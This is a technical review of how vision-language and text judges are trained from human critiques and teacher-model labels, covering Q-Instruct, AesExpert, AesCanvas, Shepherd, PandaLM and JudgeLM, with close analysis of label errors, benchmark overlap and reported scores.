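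Wu and colleagues chose written feedback over scores because raters can write which part of a photograph is dark, while a single brightness score can't describe a photograph with one dark corner and one that is too bright. The order of the feedback also shows how a rater reached the verdict, for instance by deciding that a dark but sharp picture is acceptable.

Alongside each image, the raters saw a list of attributes they might mention and, for the about 92% of images that had one in their source dataset, the average score from earlier raters. According to the supplement to *Q-Instruct*, the aim was to make the feedbacks explain the scores. Wu and colleagues point out that feedbacks on the same image are consistent, but showing everyone the same score must have contributed to that.

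### Three prompts and four kinds of item

Each feedback serves unchanged as the answer to a general instruction to describe and rate the image. ChatGPT wrote the other items. The supplement prints the three prompts, which ask for the following:

- What and how questions, with answers as short as possible. ChatGPT also writes several false answers to each question, which should be plausible but contradict the description.
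- Yes-or-no questions, with about as many "Yes" answers as "No" answers. ChatGPT may ask about defects that the description doesn't mention, and the answer to those questions should be "No".
- Conversations about the causes of a defect, ways to take a better picture, editing tools, people who might like the image, or anything else that fits the description.

The prompts contain the description but not the image, so ChatGPT had no way to check an answer against the picture.

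In one example from Wu and colleagues, a rater wrote that the picture shows a singer, lacks clarity, and has weak lighting, dull colours, some bright spots and a blurry texture. The rater concluded that the quality is poor. The table shows items that the team presents with this feedback.

| Kind of item | Total in dataset | Question | Answer | Did the rater say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 58,000 | Describe the image's low-level properties and rate its quality. | The whole feedback | Yes |
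| What or how | 76,000 | How is the overall clarity? | Poor | Yes |
| What or how | (same) | What is the main subject? | The singing singer | Yes |
| Yes-or-no | 57,000 | Is the texture blurry? | Yes | Yes |
| Yes-or-no | (same) | Is the image very colourful? | No | It follows from "dull" |
| Conversation | 12,000 | What causes the slightly blurry background? | Possibly a shallow depth of field, with the camera focused on the main subject | No |

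The conversation may belong to another image, since this rater didn't mention the background. Altogether there are about 200,000 items. The team also made multiple-choice versions of the questions. A question about the singer's lighting could offer "weak", "bright" and "even", with the last two from ChatGPT.

### Labels that no rater gave

About 28,500 of the yes-or-no items have the answer "No". In the main paper, Wu and colleagues describe these answers as contrasting with the feedback, as when a rater calls the colours dull and the question is whether the image is colourful. But the prompt also has GPT write "No" answers about things the rater didn't mention. The team doesn't report how many answers were produced this way.

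A rater's failure to mention a defect is only weak evidence that the defect is absent. Two raters in Q-Pathway described the same photograph of a candle. Both said it was badly out of focus, but only one mentioned that the area around the candle was overexposed. If ChatGPT wrote a question about overexposure, the prompt would produce a "Yes" from one rater's feedback and a "No" from the other's.

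A simple calculation shows how often this could go wrong. Let p be the share of images that have a certain defect, and m the chance that a rater mentions the defect when it is there. If raters never report a defect that is absent, the share of wrong labels among the "No" answers based on silence is

P(present | not mentioned) = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 30% of the images are noisy and raters mention the noise in 60% of them. Then about 15% of these "No" answers are wrong. All of these errors train the model to say that a defect is absent when it is present, and they are most common for defects that people rarely mention. Every image had at least three feedbacks, so the team could easily have allowed a "No" only when three independent raters all failed to mention the defect. That would have reduced the error in this example to about 3%.

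The false options have a similar weakness. One question in the dataset is which issue an image has, and the options are noise, blur and underexposure. Blur is marked as correct, but a blurred photograph can also be noisy. ChatGPT's instructions were to write false options that contradict the description, and "noise" doesn't contradict "blur".

In the conversations, ChatGPT supplies most of the content. A rater who calls a background blurry doesn't record whether the photographer intended the blur, missed the focus or moved the camera, so ChatGPT picks a likely cause. Its advice, such as using natural light, is sensible but would suit almost any dark photograph. The conversations make up only about 6% of the dataset, and they teach the model to talk about photography more than to judge a particular picture.

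### Results on questions and descriptions

Wu and colleagues trained four vision-language models from 2023 and tested them on LLVisionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about low-level properties. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, on the 1,495 questions in the test half.

| Type of question | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
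| Yes-or-no | 64.6% | 78.7% | +14.1 |
| What | 59.2% | 64.0% | +4.8 |
| How | 55.8% | 63.8% | +8.0 |
| All | 60.1% | 69.3% | +9.2 |

Random guessing would score 38%. The other three models gained between 7 and 9 points. The standard error of each overall figure is about 1.2 points, so chance can't explain gains of this size. Most of the improvement was in recognising distortions. LLaVA-v1.5-7B rose from 48.0% to 65.3% on questions about distortions of the whole image, but only from 67.3% to 69.0% on whole-image questions about other properties, such as colour and composition.

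This is largely an in-domain test. *Q-Bench+* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the 2,990 images in the development and test halves, and about 90% come from datasets that also supplied images for Q-Instruct. The questions are of the same three types. Some images must also appear in both sets, because Q-Instruct used about 95% of SPAQ's 11,125 images, leaving fewer than 530, and LLVisionQA contains 800 images from SPAQ. At least 270 of those 800 were therefore training images, although the questions about them were different.

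The large gain on yes-or-no questions may partly come from the model saying "no" more readily. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some models prefer to answer "yes", and they made "no" the correct answer to about 40% of these questions. A model that always said "yes" would thus score about 60%, not far below LLaVA's 64.6% before training. Training on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers could correct this bias without improving the model's perception of images. One of Wu and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. LLaVA trained on Q-Instruct without any general image data gained 10.4 points on yes-or-no questions but only 0.2 on "what" questions and 0.6 on "how" questions. Separate accuracy figures for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would help test it.

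The trained models also wrote descriptions of 499 images. A GPT model compared these with descriptions by people experienced in the field and scored each out of 2 for completeness, precision and relevance. Averaged over the four models and two ways of training them, relevance rose by 0.31 and completeness by 0.17, but precision by only 0.04. The models learned to discuss image quality but made almost as many mistakes about it as before. For example, when asked to rate a photograph, LLaVA counted the hot dogs on a grill before training and discussed texture, blur and noise afterwards.

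### Did the models learn to score without numbers?

Wu and colleagues also turned the models' answers into scores with UniEval's formula, using the probabilities of "good" and "poor" instead of "Yes" and "No". The training items contain no numerical scores, yet LLaVA-v1.5-7B's Spearman correlation with human scores rose from 0.463 to 0.809 on KonIQ-10k, a set of everyday photographs, and from 0.443 to 0.880 on SPAQ. Wu and colleagues suggest that models can learn to score without numerical supervision.

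The claim needs qualifying, because the raters saw a score for most images before they wrote a verdict. The verdicts the model trained on are therefore partly a rough copy of the scores in words. An image with an average score of 20, for example, probably had "poor" in its feedback. This matters most for SPAQ, since the model had trained on nearly all of its images. But the model did more than memorise verdicts. On three datasets that contributed no images to Q-Instruct, including one of computer-generated images and one of videos, the average gain across the four models was 0.243. Testing whether text alone is enough would require feedback from raters who hadn't seen the scores.

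Later work suggests that a model may need to learn little to score images well. *Lost in Read-out* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied five general vision-language models from 2026 by fitting simple linear formulas, known as probes, to their internal activity. On KonIQ-10k, probes of the last language layer reached correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with human scores, while the models' own "good" or "poor" answers reached only 0.54 to 0.80. The models had the information but used it badly when answering, giving too much weight to bright colours and too little to sharpness compared with people.

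Li and colleagues then rewrote a single neuron in the last layer, using 2,000 human scores. This raised the smallest model from 0.642 to 0.800, and using only 100 scores produced 61% of that gain. Q-Instruct may have worked similarly, by teaching models to express what they could already detect, although Li and colleagues did not test the 2023 models. Their edit helped with "good" and "poor" and similar word pairs, but made almost no difference on yes-or-no questions or ratings from 1 to 5. This suggests that a judge can learn to answer one question format well without improving on another, which is a reason to train on several.

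### What each kind of item added

LLaVA-v1.5-7B reached 67.6% on LLVisionQA when trained only on the question items and 69.3% when trained on all four kinds. Its descriptions had a total score of 3.21 out of 6 before training, 3.74 after training on the human feedback alone, and 3.86 after training on the full dataset. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on each kind of item improves performance on the others. As with X-Eval, though, the full dataset is also larger, and the 1.7-point difference on LLVisionQA is not much bigger than the sampling error.

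Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Q-Adapt*, got a different result with this kind of data. A model trained only on the long descriptions did better than one also trained on short questions, even at answering short questions. They argue that questions about single properties narrow the model's attention, while descriptions teach it to consider the whole image. They therefore trained on descriptions first and added the questions later, with most of the model frozen. Wu and colleagues had not tested a model trained on descriptions alone on the short questions, so their experiments could not have shown this.

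General image data turned out to matter more than the mix of quality items. Vision-language models normally learn to follow instructions from large datasets about objects, scenes and text in images. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of combining this training with Q-Instruct:

| Training of LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Accuracy on LLVisionQA |
|---|---|
| General data only | 60.1% |
| Q-Instruct instead of general data | 64.1% |
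| General data first, then Q-Instruct | 67.4% |
| Both mixed together | 69.3% |

This makes sense because many questions about quality depend on the content. For example, a model has to find the child's face to say whether it is sharp.

### Loss of general ability

Wu and colleagues report that their models got worse at general-purpose tests, especially those that depend on language or reasoning, even though training included general data. InternLM-XComposer-VL, the strongest of their four models, fell from 74.4% to 71.4% on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, and from third to seventh place among 31 models. They also acknowledge that their judges scored 68% to 71% on LLVisionQA, below an average person's score of about 74%.

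The damage can be much greater when a judge learns only to score. Li, Cai and colleagues tested models trained on ratings of image quality in the style of Q-Align, a judge that answers with one of five words from "bad" to "excellent". They trained some of the models themselves and took the others from a public collection. Without safeguards, the models lost between 4 and 44 points on LLVisionQA, although its questions are also about image quality. Those trained by updating all their parameters couldn't answer any of 40 simple factual questions. When asked about a capital city, one public model replied that "the capital of the image is good".

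Li, Cai and colleagues prevented this with a standard precaution: they added a penalty to the training loss whenever a model's answers to ordinary questions moved away from those of the original model. With this penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model kept its improved scoring and its factual answers, and gained about 3 points on LLVisionQA. The decline in general ability therefore results from how developers train a judge, and they can avoid much of it.

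### Q-SiT: scoring and explaining in one model

Q-Instruct trained models to explain, and Q-Align trained them to score. *VQualA 2025 Challenge on Visual Quality Comparison for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes the two as successive steps in the same line of work. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined them in *Q-SiT*. They divided the range of human scores into five equal parts, labelled these with Q-Align's five words, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the labels together with Q-Instruct and general image data. To get a score, they number the words from 1 to 5 and average the numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each word. If the model gives "fair" 0.5, "good" 0.4 and "excellent" 0.1, the score is 3.6.

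The proportions of the three kinds of data affected the result, but trying many mixtures on the full model would have taken a lot of compute. The team instead searched for a good mixture with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, then adjusted that mixture slightly while training the full model. They also removed images that appear in the tests, which left about 150,000 of Q-Instruct's 200,000 items.

| Training data | Scoring (average correlation) | LLVisionQA accuracy |
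|---|---|---|
| All three, in tuned proportions | 0.861 | 75.6% |
| All three, in untuned proportions | 0.855 | 73.2% |
| Without the scores | 0.800 | 75.4% |
| Without Q-Instruct | 0.857 | 72.1% |
| Without general data | 0.859 | 74.4% |

Q-SiT shows that one model can learn both to score and to explain without getting noticeably worse at either. Zhang and colleagues also argue that learning to score helps a model explain, because Q-SiT beat a version of Q-Instruct retrained on the same base model, which reached 72.3%. Their own table hardly supports this, since Q-SiT answers questions almost as well when trained without the scores (75.4%). Its lead over the retrained Q-Instruct must come mainly from something else, probably the general data and the choice of proportions. Training on Q-Instruct's items also helps scoring very little, raising the result only from 0.857 to 0.861.

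General models had caught up by then. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model of similar size with no special training in image quality, scored 75.2%, and GPT-4o scored 77.9%. Zhang and colleagues also report that junior human raters scored 74.3% and senior ones 81.7%. The "average human" in *Q-Instruct* seems to correspond to the junior raters, so Q-SiT had passed that level but was still 6 points behind the senior raters.

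### Hallucination and the "No" rule

If the conversion taught models that unmentioned defects are absent, models trained on Q-Instruct should overlook defects. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) report one case consistent with this in *Investigate the Low-level Visual Perception in Vision-Language based Image Quality Assessment*. They showed a Q-Instruct model a photograph damaged by compression, and it answered that the image had no specific distortion. Raters describing everyday photographs probably mention compression far less often than blur, so treating unmentioned defects as absent would produce false "No" answers about compression.

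They also tested whether models could name the distortion in 3,576 images, with seven types of distortion and "clean" as the possible answers. The Q-Instruct model was right 9.05% of the time and its base model 14.92%, while random guessing would give 12.5%. The comparison may be uneven, because the team mentions giving the base model a list of options but doesn't mention giving one to the Q-Instruct model. The errors aren't clear evidence of the "No" rule, because the Q-Instruct model mostly answered "blur" or "jitter". Li and colleagues attribute the errors to overfitting to the templates in the training data. The same type of model reached 91.45% after they trained it on labelled distortions, so it can learn to tell them apart.

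Sun, Min and colleagues looked at false answers about image quality more broadly. An earlier test of 15 models, Sun, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Explore the Hallucination on Low-level Perception for MLLMs*, had found that models are poor at recognising what they can't tell from an image. For *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness* (2025), Sun, Min and colleagues took the human feedback and the conversations from Q-Instruct and had GPT-4o write new short questions, again with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. They gave every question three answers:

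1. The preferred answer comes from the feedback, the conversations or GPT-4o.
2. The middle answer has "I don't know" in place of part of the preferred answer.
3. For the worst answer, a model fills in the missing part without the image.

Training then makes this order more probable. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ measure how much more likely the trained model is to give each answer than the original model was. The probability of the right order is

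P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃) × e^r₂ / (e^r₂ + e^r₃)

At the start all three values are 0 and the probability is 1/6. If they become 2, 1 and 0, it rises to 0.49.

The test consists of 2,990 multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. Sun and colleagues count a refusal as appropriate if the model picks a wrong answer once they remove that option. Without the team's training, the 12 open models refused appropriately on at most 0.6% of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o on 1.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 4.7%. Training raised the rate for the team's own model from 0.1% to 3.7%, and its accuracy on all questions from 72.8% to 81.3%. Of the questions it didn't get right, the trained model still declined only 28% of the yes-or-no ones, compared with 65% of the "what" questions.

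These results don't show whether the "No" rule did harm. The 12 open models had not trained on Q-Instruct and were just as unlikely to answer "I don't know", so the rule can't be the only cause. Sun and colleagues don't report having people check the "no" answers against the images. Their method ranks the labelled answer above "I don't know", so when the label is an incorrect "no", training pushes the model away from the more honest reply.

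One of their comparisons bears on the quality of the yes-or-no items. They repeated the preference training with one part of the dataset at a time. Training on descriptions and conversations alone brought accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 78.7%, compared with 77.0% for the yes-or-no items alone. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer content of the longer texts, which agrees with what Lu and colleagues found. Wrong labels among the short items would have the same effect. Separating the two explanations would require checking a sample of the "no" items against their pictures.

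## AesExpert: critiques of beauty turned into 409,000 training items

*AesExpert* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) applied Q-Instruct's method to beauty, with GPT-4 as the teacher model. Someone could check the answers to most of Q-Instruct's questions by looking at the picture again, but beauty is partly a matter of taste, so two careful people can give opposite answers about the same picture.

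### Forty-eight raters and three questions

The 21,904 images come from 13 existing datasets. Just over half are photographs, and the rest split almost evenly between artworks and AI-generated images.

Forty-eight people wrote the critiques. All had finished high school, had some photography experience and attended two training sessions. Six were art practitioners and nine researched image aesthetics. These 15 focused on the artworks and AI-generated images, which the team considered harder to judge. The other 33 needed no professional background.

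The raters answered three questions about each image, from coarse to fine:

1. How good does it look? Raters had five grades in mind but used their own words, such as "beautiful" or "average".
2. What makes it better or worse? They discussed clarity, colour, light, subject and composition, and could suggest improvements to weak images.
3. What feelings does it convey? They described things like an unusual viewpoint, interesting content or an emotion, and how these affected the image's appeal.

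The answers form AesFeedback, a set of 88,000 critiques, or about four per image.

### Conversion when raters disagree

As in Q-Instruct, each critique is used unchanged as one training item. GPT-4 wrote the other 321,000 or so items, almost four fifths of the full dataset, AesMMIT. These are yes-or-no, "what", "how" and "why" questions with short answers, and multiple-choice versions with added wrong options. Suppose a rater wrote that the path leads the eye to the house but the colours are dull. GPT-4 could write "What leads the eye to the house?", "How are the colours?" or "Why might the image seem flat?"

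Raters who disagree can produce contradictory items. Suppose three raters like a composition, one dislikes it, and GPT-4 turns each opinion into the same yes-or-no question. If p is the probability that the model gives to "Yes", the loss on these four answers is

L(p) = −[3 log p + log(1 − p)]

This is smallest when p is 3/4, the share of raters who liked the composition, so a model can in principle learn how divided people are. A test that scores only the model's preferred answer won't show whether it has learned this.

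As *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* explains, psychologists distinguish shared taste, which makes people's ratings agree, from private taste, which makes them differ. A judge trained on pooled critiques can learn shared taste, but it can't learn one person's private taste without knowing which critiques that person wrote. Recruiting specialists may not make the labels more consistent. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, people rated reproductions of artworks using common terms from art criticism. They agreed on whether a work was warm or cold, happy or sad, and heavy or light, but not on most other terms. Those who knew more about art didn't agree more than the others.

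### Results on AesBench

The team trained three models and tested them on *AesBench* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). This benchmark has 2,800 images, with questions and answers from 32 experts (researchers, teachers and art students). The table compares the largest AesExpert model with its base model and with GPT-4V, OpenAI's general vision-language model from 2023.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5-13B | AesExpert-13B | GPT-4V |
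|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: questions about colour, composition and so on | 71.6% | 79.5% | 72.1% |
| Empathy: questions about emotion and mood | 72.1% | 84.9% | 70.2% |
| Assessment: is the aesthetic quality high, medium or low? | 49.8% | 59.6% | 50.9% |
| Interpretation: a written explanation, scored out of 2 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.30 |

AesExpert was ahead on every task, but it was much better at answering questions about an image than at judging how good the image was, where random guessing would score 33%. Huang, Sheng and colleagues also report an overall score of 89.5%, which is misleading because they averaged the four results and counted the score of 1.34 out of 2 as 134%. Counting it as 67% gives an average of 72.8%, compared with 64.5% for GPT-4V.

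The benchmark, *AesBench*, is close to an in-domain test, although different people wrote its questions. Its images come from the same 13 datasets as the training data, its questions are of the same four types, and the team doesn't mention checking whether any images appear in both sets. Seven of the nine people who wrote *AesExpert* also worked on *AesBench*.

A GPT model graded the written explanations by comparing them with an expert's text, without seeing the image, so it couldn't recognise a correct remark that the expert hadn't made. The prompt also helped the models being graded by telling them whether the image's quality was high, medium or low. Most of the improvement was in precision. For the 7-billion-parameter model, precision rose from 0.95 to 1.40 out of 2, while relevance and completeness hardly changed. Q-Instruct had shown the opposite pattern. Huang, Sheng and colleagues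 credit the human critiques with reducing invented details. Shorter answers might have a similar effect, since they contain fewer claims that could be wrong. In a later test, AesExpert's critiques averaged only 36 words.

### Grading artworks

Accuracy on the assessment task depended heavily on the kind of image.

| Images | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50.1% | 61.4% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
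| Artworks | 48.1% | 47.6% | 49.6% | 53.7% |
| AI-generated images | 35.0% | 45.7% | 38.7% | 52.1% |

The 7B model did not get better at predicting an expert's grade for artworks. With 802 artworks in the test, the standard error of each figure is about 1.8 points, so even the larger model's gain of 4.1 points is uncertain. The 7B model did learn something about describing art, since its accuracy on perception questions about artworks rose by 9 points.

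Huang, Sheng and colleagues suggest that art is too abstract. Disagreement between people may also play a part. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* cites earlier findings that people disagree more about artworks than about natural scenes. AesBench required only one expert per image, so a grade may be one person's opinion. If 60% of experts would rate a painting "high", 30% "medium" and 10% "low", no judge can expect to match a randomly chosen expert more than 60% of the time.

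### The gain on "how" questions

The 13B model's accuracy on perception questions rose by 15.6 points for "how" questions but only 2.4 for yes-or-no questions. The 7B model improved more evenly. It can also be compared with Q-Instruct, which has the same base model but was not trained on AesMMIT.

| Perception questions | Random guessing | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Q-Instruct | AesExpert-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
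| Yes-or-no | 50.0% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 70.7% |
| What | 27.4% | 58.9% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| How | 27.3% | 70.7% | 85.3% | 90.3% |
| Why | 25.0% | 81.2% | 86.3% | 88.1% |

Part of the difference arises because random guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, which leaves less room to score above chance. *AesTest* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with the formula for Cohen's kappa, using the accuracy of random guessing as the chance-agreement term.

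On this scale, the 7B model gained 0.27 on "how" questions and 0.17 on yes-or-no questions, a much smaller difference. The 13B model still gained much more on "how" questions (0.21) than on yes-or-no questions (0.05).

The results can't explain what remains, because each type of question also asks about different things. Q-Instruct offers a clue. It achieved about three quarters of AesExpert-7B's gain on "how" questions after training on descriptions of sharpness, noise and colour, so most of that gain doesn't require critiques of beauty. Several explanations are possible, and researchers could test each one:

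- "How" questions may mostly ask for a grade, such as "good" or "poor", and both datasets give plenty of practice at that. Asking about the same property of the same image in both formats would separate the format from the content.
- AesMMIT may contain more "how" items. Retraining with equal numbers of each type would settle this.
- The wording of the options may give the answer away. LLaVA already scored 81% on "why" questions before this training, which is suspiciously high. Running the test without the images would show how much the models can guess.
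- Experts may disagree more about the yes-or-no questions. A second expert could answer a sample of each type.

### Fewer comments, better critic

Huang, Sheng and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on AVA-Comments, which has 1.46 million comments on over 250,000 photographs. That is about 16 times as many comments as AesFeedback has critiques. The model still wrote worse explanations, especially in precision, than one trained on AesFeedback alone. Training on all of AesMMIT gave the best results.

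This suggests that the quality of feedback can matter more than the amount. A comment such as "great shot" teaches a model little, while AesFeedback's raters had to give reasons. But AesFeedback also resembles the test, AesBench, more closely than AVA does, since more than half of AesBench's images are artworks or AI-generated and AVA is a collection of photographs from 2012. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of comments and critiques, all about photographs, and have people grade the results.

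### Tests by other researchers

AesExpert did much worse on benchmarks that other teams built. AesTest has 8,757 multiple-choice questions on skills such as recognising styles, choosing edits and framing a photograph. AesExpert-7B scored 39%, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer general model of the same size, both scored 50%. Amateurs scored 43% and professional photographers 54%, but Wang and colleagues tested only ten amateurs and five professionals, on a sample of 100 questions.

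In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered professional designs by moving elements or changing fonts and colours, then had people decide whether the result was flawed. On yes-or-no questions about these designs, AesExpert-7B was right 40.6% of the time, LLaVA-13B 56.4% and GPT-5 72.5%. The prompts contained structured data about each design's layout, which may have lowered AesExpert's score because it was trained on plain questions.

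### AesCanvas: models write the critiques

By August 2026, models could write the critiques themselves. For *AesCanvas*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 54,300 photographs, paintings and virtual images, such as game scenes and AI-generated pictures. A Gemini model chose what to discuss in each image, a GLM model wrote questions and answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 filtered them. This produced 519,136 training pairs. People checked only a sample of 1,000 pairs. In 970 of them, none of the five reviewers found a serious fault.

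Training Qwen3-VL, an open general model, on these pairs seems to have taught it the teacher's phrasing more than the teacher's judgment. Its wording moved closer to the reference critiques, raising its BLEU score from 5.1 to 12.2. But an automatic measure of similarity in meaning fell from 0.827 to 0.787, and a measure of how well the text matches the image fell from 0.313 to 0.285.

Hu and colleagues also built a test of 301 cases in which a judge must decide whether an image suits a particular use. In one case, the image is a moonlit tea scene and the use is a Chinese Mid-Autumn Festival poster. The picture is attractive, but its characters come from a Japanese series, so the correct answer is "no". Four researchers decided the correct answers.

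| Model | Kind | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | General, open | 42.2% |
| ArtQuant | Specialised in aesthetics | 29.6% |
| Q-SiT | Specialised in aesthetics | 19.6% |
| AesExpert | Specialised in aesthetics | 18.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | General, AesExpert's base | 12.6% |

AesExpert improved on its base model, but always answering "no" would have scored 62% on the 291 cases with two options. Hu and colleagues attribute the specialised models' errors to a tendency to accept attractive images. That can't be the whole explanation, because their published rates imply that AesExpert said "yes" to 163 of the 180 unsuitable images but only 31 of the 111 suitable ones. A model that said "yes" equally often but at random would have been right about 46% of the time.

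The wording of the questions probably misled it. In several published examples, the question includes someone's mistaken opinion, such as a claim that a picture of American soldiers fits an exhibition about the British army. A model that agrees with such opinions will be wrong repeatedly, however well it interprets images. In support of this explanation, ArtQuant and ArtiMuse, another specialised model, scored only 16% on 100 of the cases when given no image. The test also requires cultural knowledge that AesExpert's training was not meant to teach.

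### Human and model graders

Hu and colleagues had two people and Claude Opus 5 grade critiques of 100 images from 1 to 5.

| Critiques by | Human graders | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| ArtiMuse | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL trained on AesCanvas | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ArtQuant | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The human graders and Claude both scored Gemini and GPT-5.2, the two large general models, far above the rest, but the humans ranked Gemini first and Claude ranked GPT-5.2 first. Their scores aren't fully comparable. The humans made four yes-or-no judgments about each critique, such as whether it was strong on visual evidence compared with the other critiques of the same image, and its score was one plus the number of yes answers. Claude also rated four qualities, but its score in the table is a separate rating of its overall impression. Its average of 5.0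 for GPT-5.2 means that almost every critique got the top mark, which left no room to score another model's critiques higher. Having Claude make the same four yes-or-no judgments would show whether the graders really disagree about the top two models.

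## Judges trained on judgments written by a stronger model

In Q-Instruct and AesExpert, the teacher models mostly rewrote what people had said. For another group of judges, beginning in 2023, the teacher also rates each output's quality, so the judge learns about human preferences only through the teacher.

### Shepherd: critiques written by people

Wang, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023), in *Shepherd*, still relied on critiques written by people. They trained a 7-billion-parameter critique model on about 8,000 examples, most of them from Stack Exchange and Reddit. They treated a post as the question, a comment on it as the answer, and a reply to the comment as the critique.

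Many replies are jokes or further questions, so the team kept only those that contained phrases such as "incorrect" or "you're right", or that led the author to edit the answer. To check accuracy, the team required any critique that called an answer wrong to have a higher vote score than the answer. The resulting critiques were informative but rough. For example, "Someone pls kill IE" is the last line of a critique of an answer about Internet Explorer.

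Expert annotators from an outside company supplied another 1,317 critiques, at a quoted $8 each. They had a correct answer to compare with the one they were criticising. By contrast, the 100,000 examples that GPT-4 judged for JudgeLM, described below, cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each.

The human critiques had some advantages. SelFee has the same base model and was trained on 178,000 examples with feedback from ChatGPT, but human raters gave Shepherd's critiques a win rate of 59.7% over SelFee's. The rate against ChatGPT's own critiques was 49.6%. Shepherd wrote more critiques of the most useful kind than ChatGPT did, but it also misjudged more answers.

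Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the critiques, and its mistakes show the risk of using it as a teacher. Alpaca, another small model, praised nearly every answer. People gave its critiques an average of 2.91 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 or more means the critique judged the answer correctly, while GPT-4 gave them 4.69. In one case, only Shepherd noticed an error in an answer, but GPT-4 missed the error and gave Shepherd's critique a low score.

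### PandaLM: verdicts from GPT-3.5

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) designed the judge in *PandaLM* to choose between versions of a model trained with different settings. They took instructions from a public dataset and collected pairs of answers from five models of about 7 billion parameters. For each pair, GPT-3.5 picked the better answer or declared a tie, gave a short reason and wrote a reference answer. The team discarded pairs whose verdict changed when the answers were swapped, which left 300,000 examples. This filter probably also removed many close calls, but it couldn't remove mistakes that GPT-3.5 made in both orders.

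Three hired annotators judged 2,500 pairs for the main test. The team dropped pairs with serious disagreement, which left 999 pairs with kappas of 0.85 to 0.88, so the test contains few pairs on which people differ. PandaLM-7B matched the human verdict on 59.3% of the 999 pairs, GPT-3.5 on 63.0% and GPT-4 on 66.5%. A 70-billion-parameter version of PandaLM reached 66.9%, only four pairs more than GPT-4.

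GPT-4's score is low for such clear cases, and ties explain most of its errors. It declared 330 ties and people declared 105, so at least 225 of its 335 errors were ties where people picked a winner. Many of these probably come from the scoring rule, which counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers.

PandaLM also needed the written reasons and reference answers. A version trained on verdicts alone scored 47.2%, the same as naming the second answer every time. A score that low may mean the training run failed, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much the reasons help.

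GPT-4 labeled the pairs in the law and biology tests, and PandaLM-70B's judgments matched those labels on 66% to 77% of the pairs. The team had people look at only 30 pairs, all from one of these tests.

### JudgeLM: three treatments of GPT-4's labels

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained judges of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on judgments written by GPT-4. They collected answers from 11 open models and gave GPT-4 each question with two answers. GPT-4 scored both answers and explained the scores. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. They used 100,000 questions for training and kept 5,000 for testing. Their base model, Vicuna, had to learn the form of a judgment as well as its content. Before training, the 13B version failed on 77% of the test questions because it didn't produce a pair of scores.

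Zhu and colleagues treated the data in three ways:

1. Swapping. They added a copy of each example with the two answers exchanged, and exchanged the scores and the references to "answer 1" and "answer 2" to match. This teaches the judge that position doesn't matter.
2. Adding a reference answer. They put a reference answer in the prompt and had GPT-4 judge the pair again. This helps when the judge lacks the knowledge to check an answer itself.
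3. Dropping the reference. They removed the reference from randomly chosen examples and used GPT-4's original judgment for those. The judge then learns to work with or without one.

GPT-4's scores changed for most examples once it saw a reference. Its labels therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the answers.

The table shows how each treatment affected a 7B judge trained on 3,500 examples. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

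| Training data | Reference in the test | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No references | No | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| No references, with swapping | No | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| References | Yes | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| No references | Yes | 73.1% | 67.8% |
| References | No | 75.7% | 73.4% |
| References dropped at random | No | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| References dropped at random | Yes | 80.4% | 81.2% |

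Swapping improved consistency much more than agreement. In Zhu and colleagues' table, a mismatch between training and test formats harmed almost only the judge trained without references, which got worse when it was given one. When tested without references, the judge trained with them did about as well as the judge trained without them. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report that judges do poorly whenever the two formats differ.

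The size of the base model mattered more than the amount of data. A 33B judge trained on 3,500 examples agreed with GPT-4 more often than a 7B judge trained on 100,000 (85.4% versus 83.7%).

GPT-4 wrote the labels for JudgeLM's own test. The team checked and re-annotated them, but still named GPT-4 as the standard when reporting results. JudgeLM-33B reached 89.0% agreement on this test, and a version without the three treatments reached 90.1%. Zhu and colleagues say that this exceeds agreement between humans, which they put at 82% at most. The comparison isn't valid, because the 82% comes from different questions and the 90% is agreement with GPT-4, JudgeLM's teacher.

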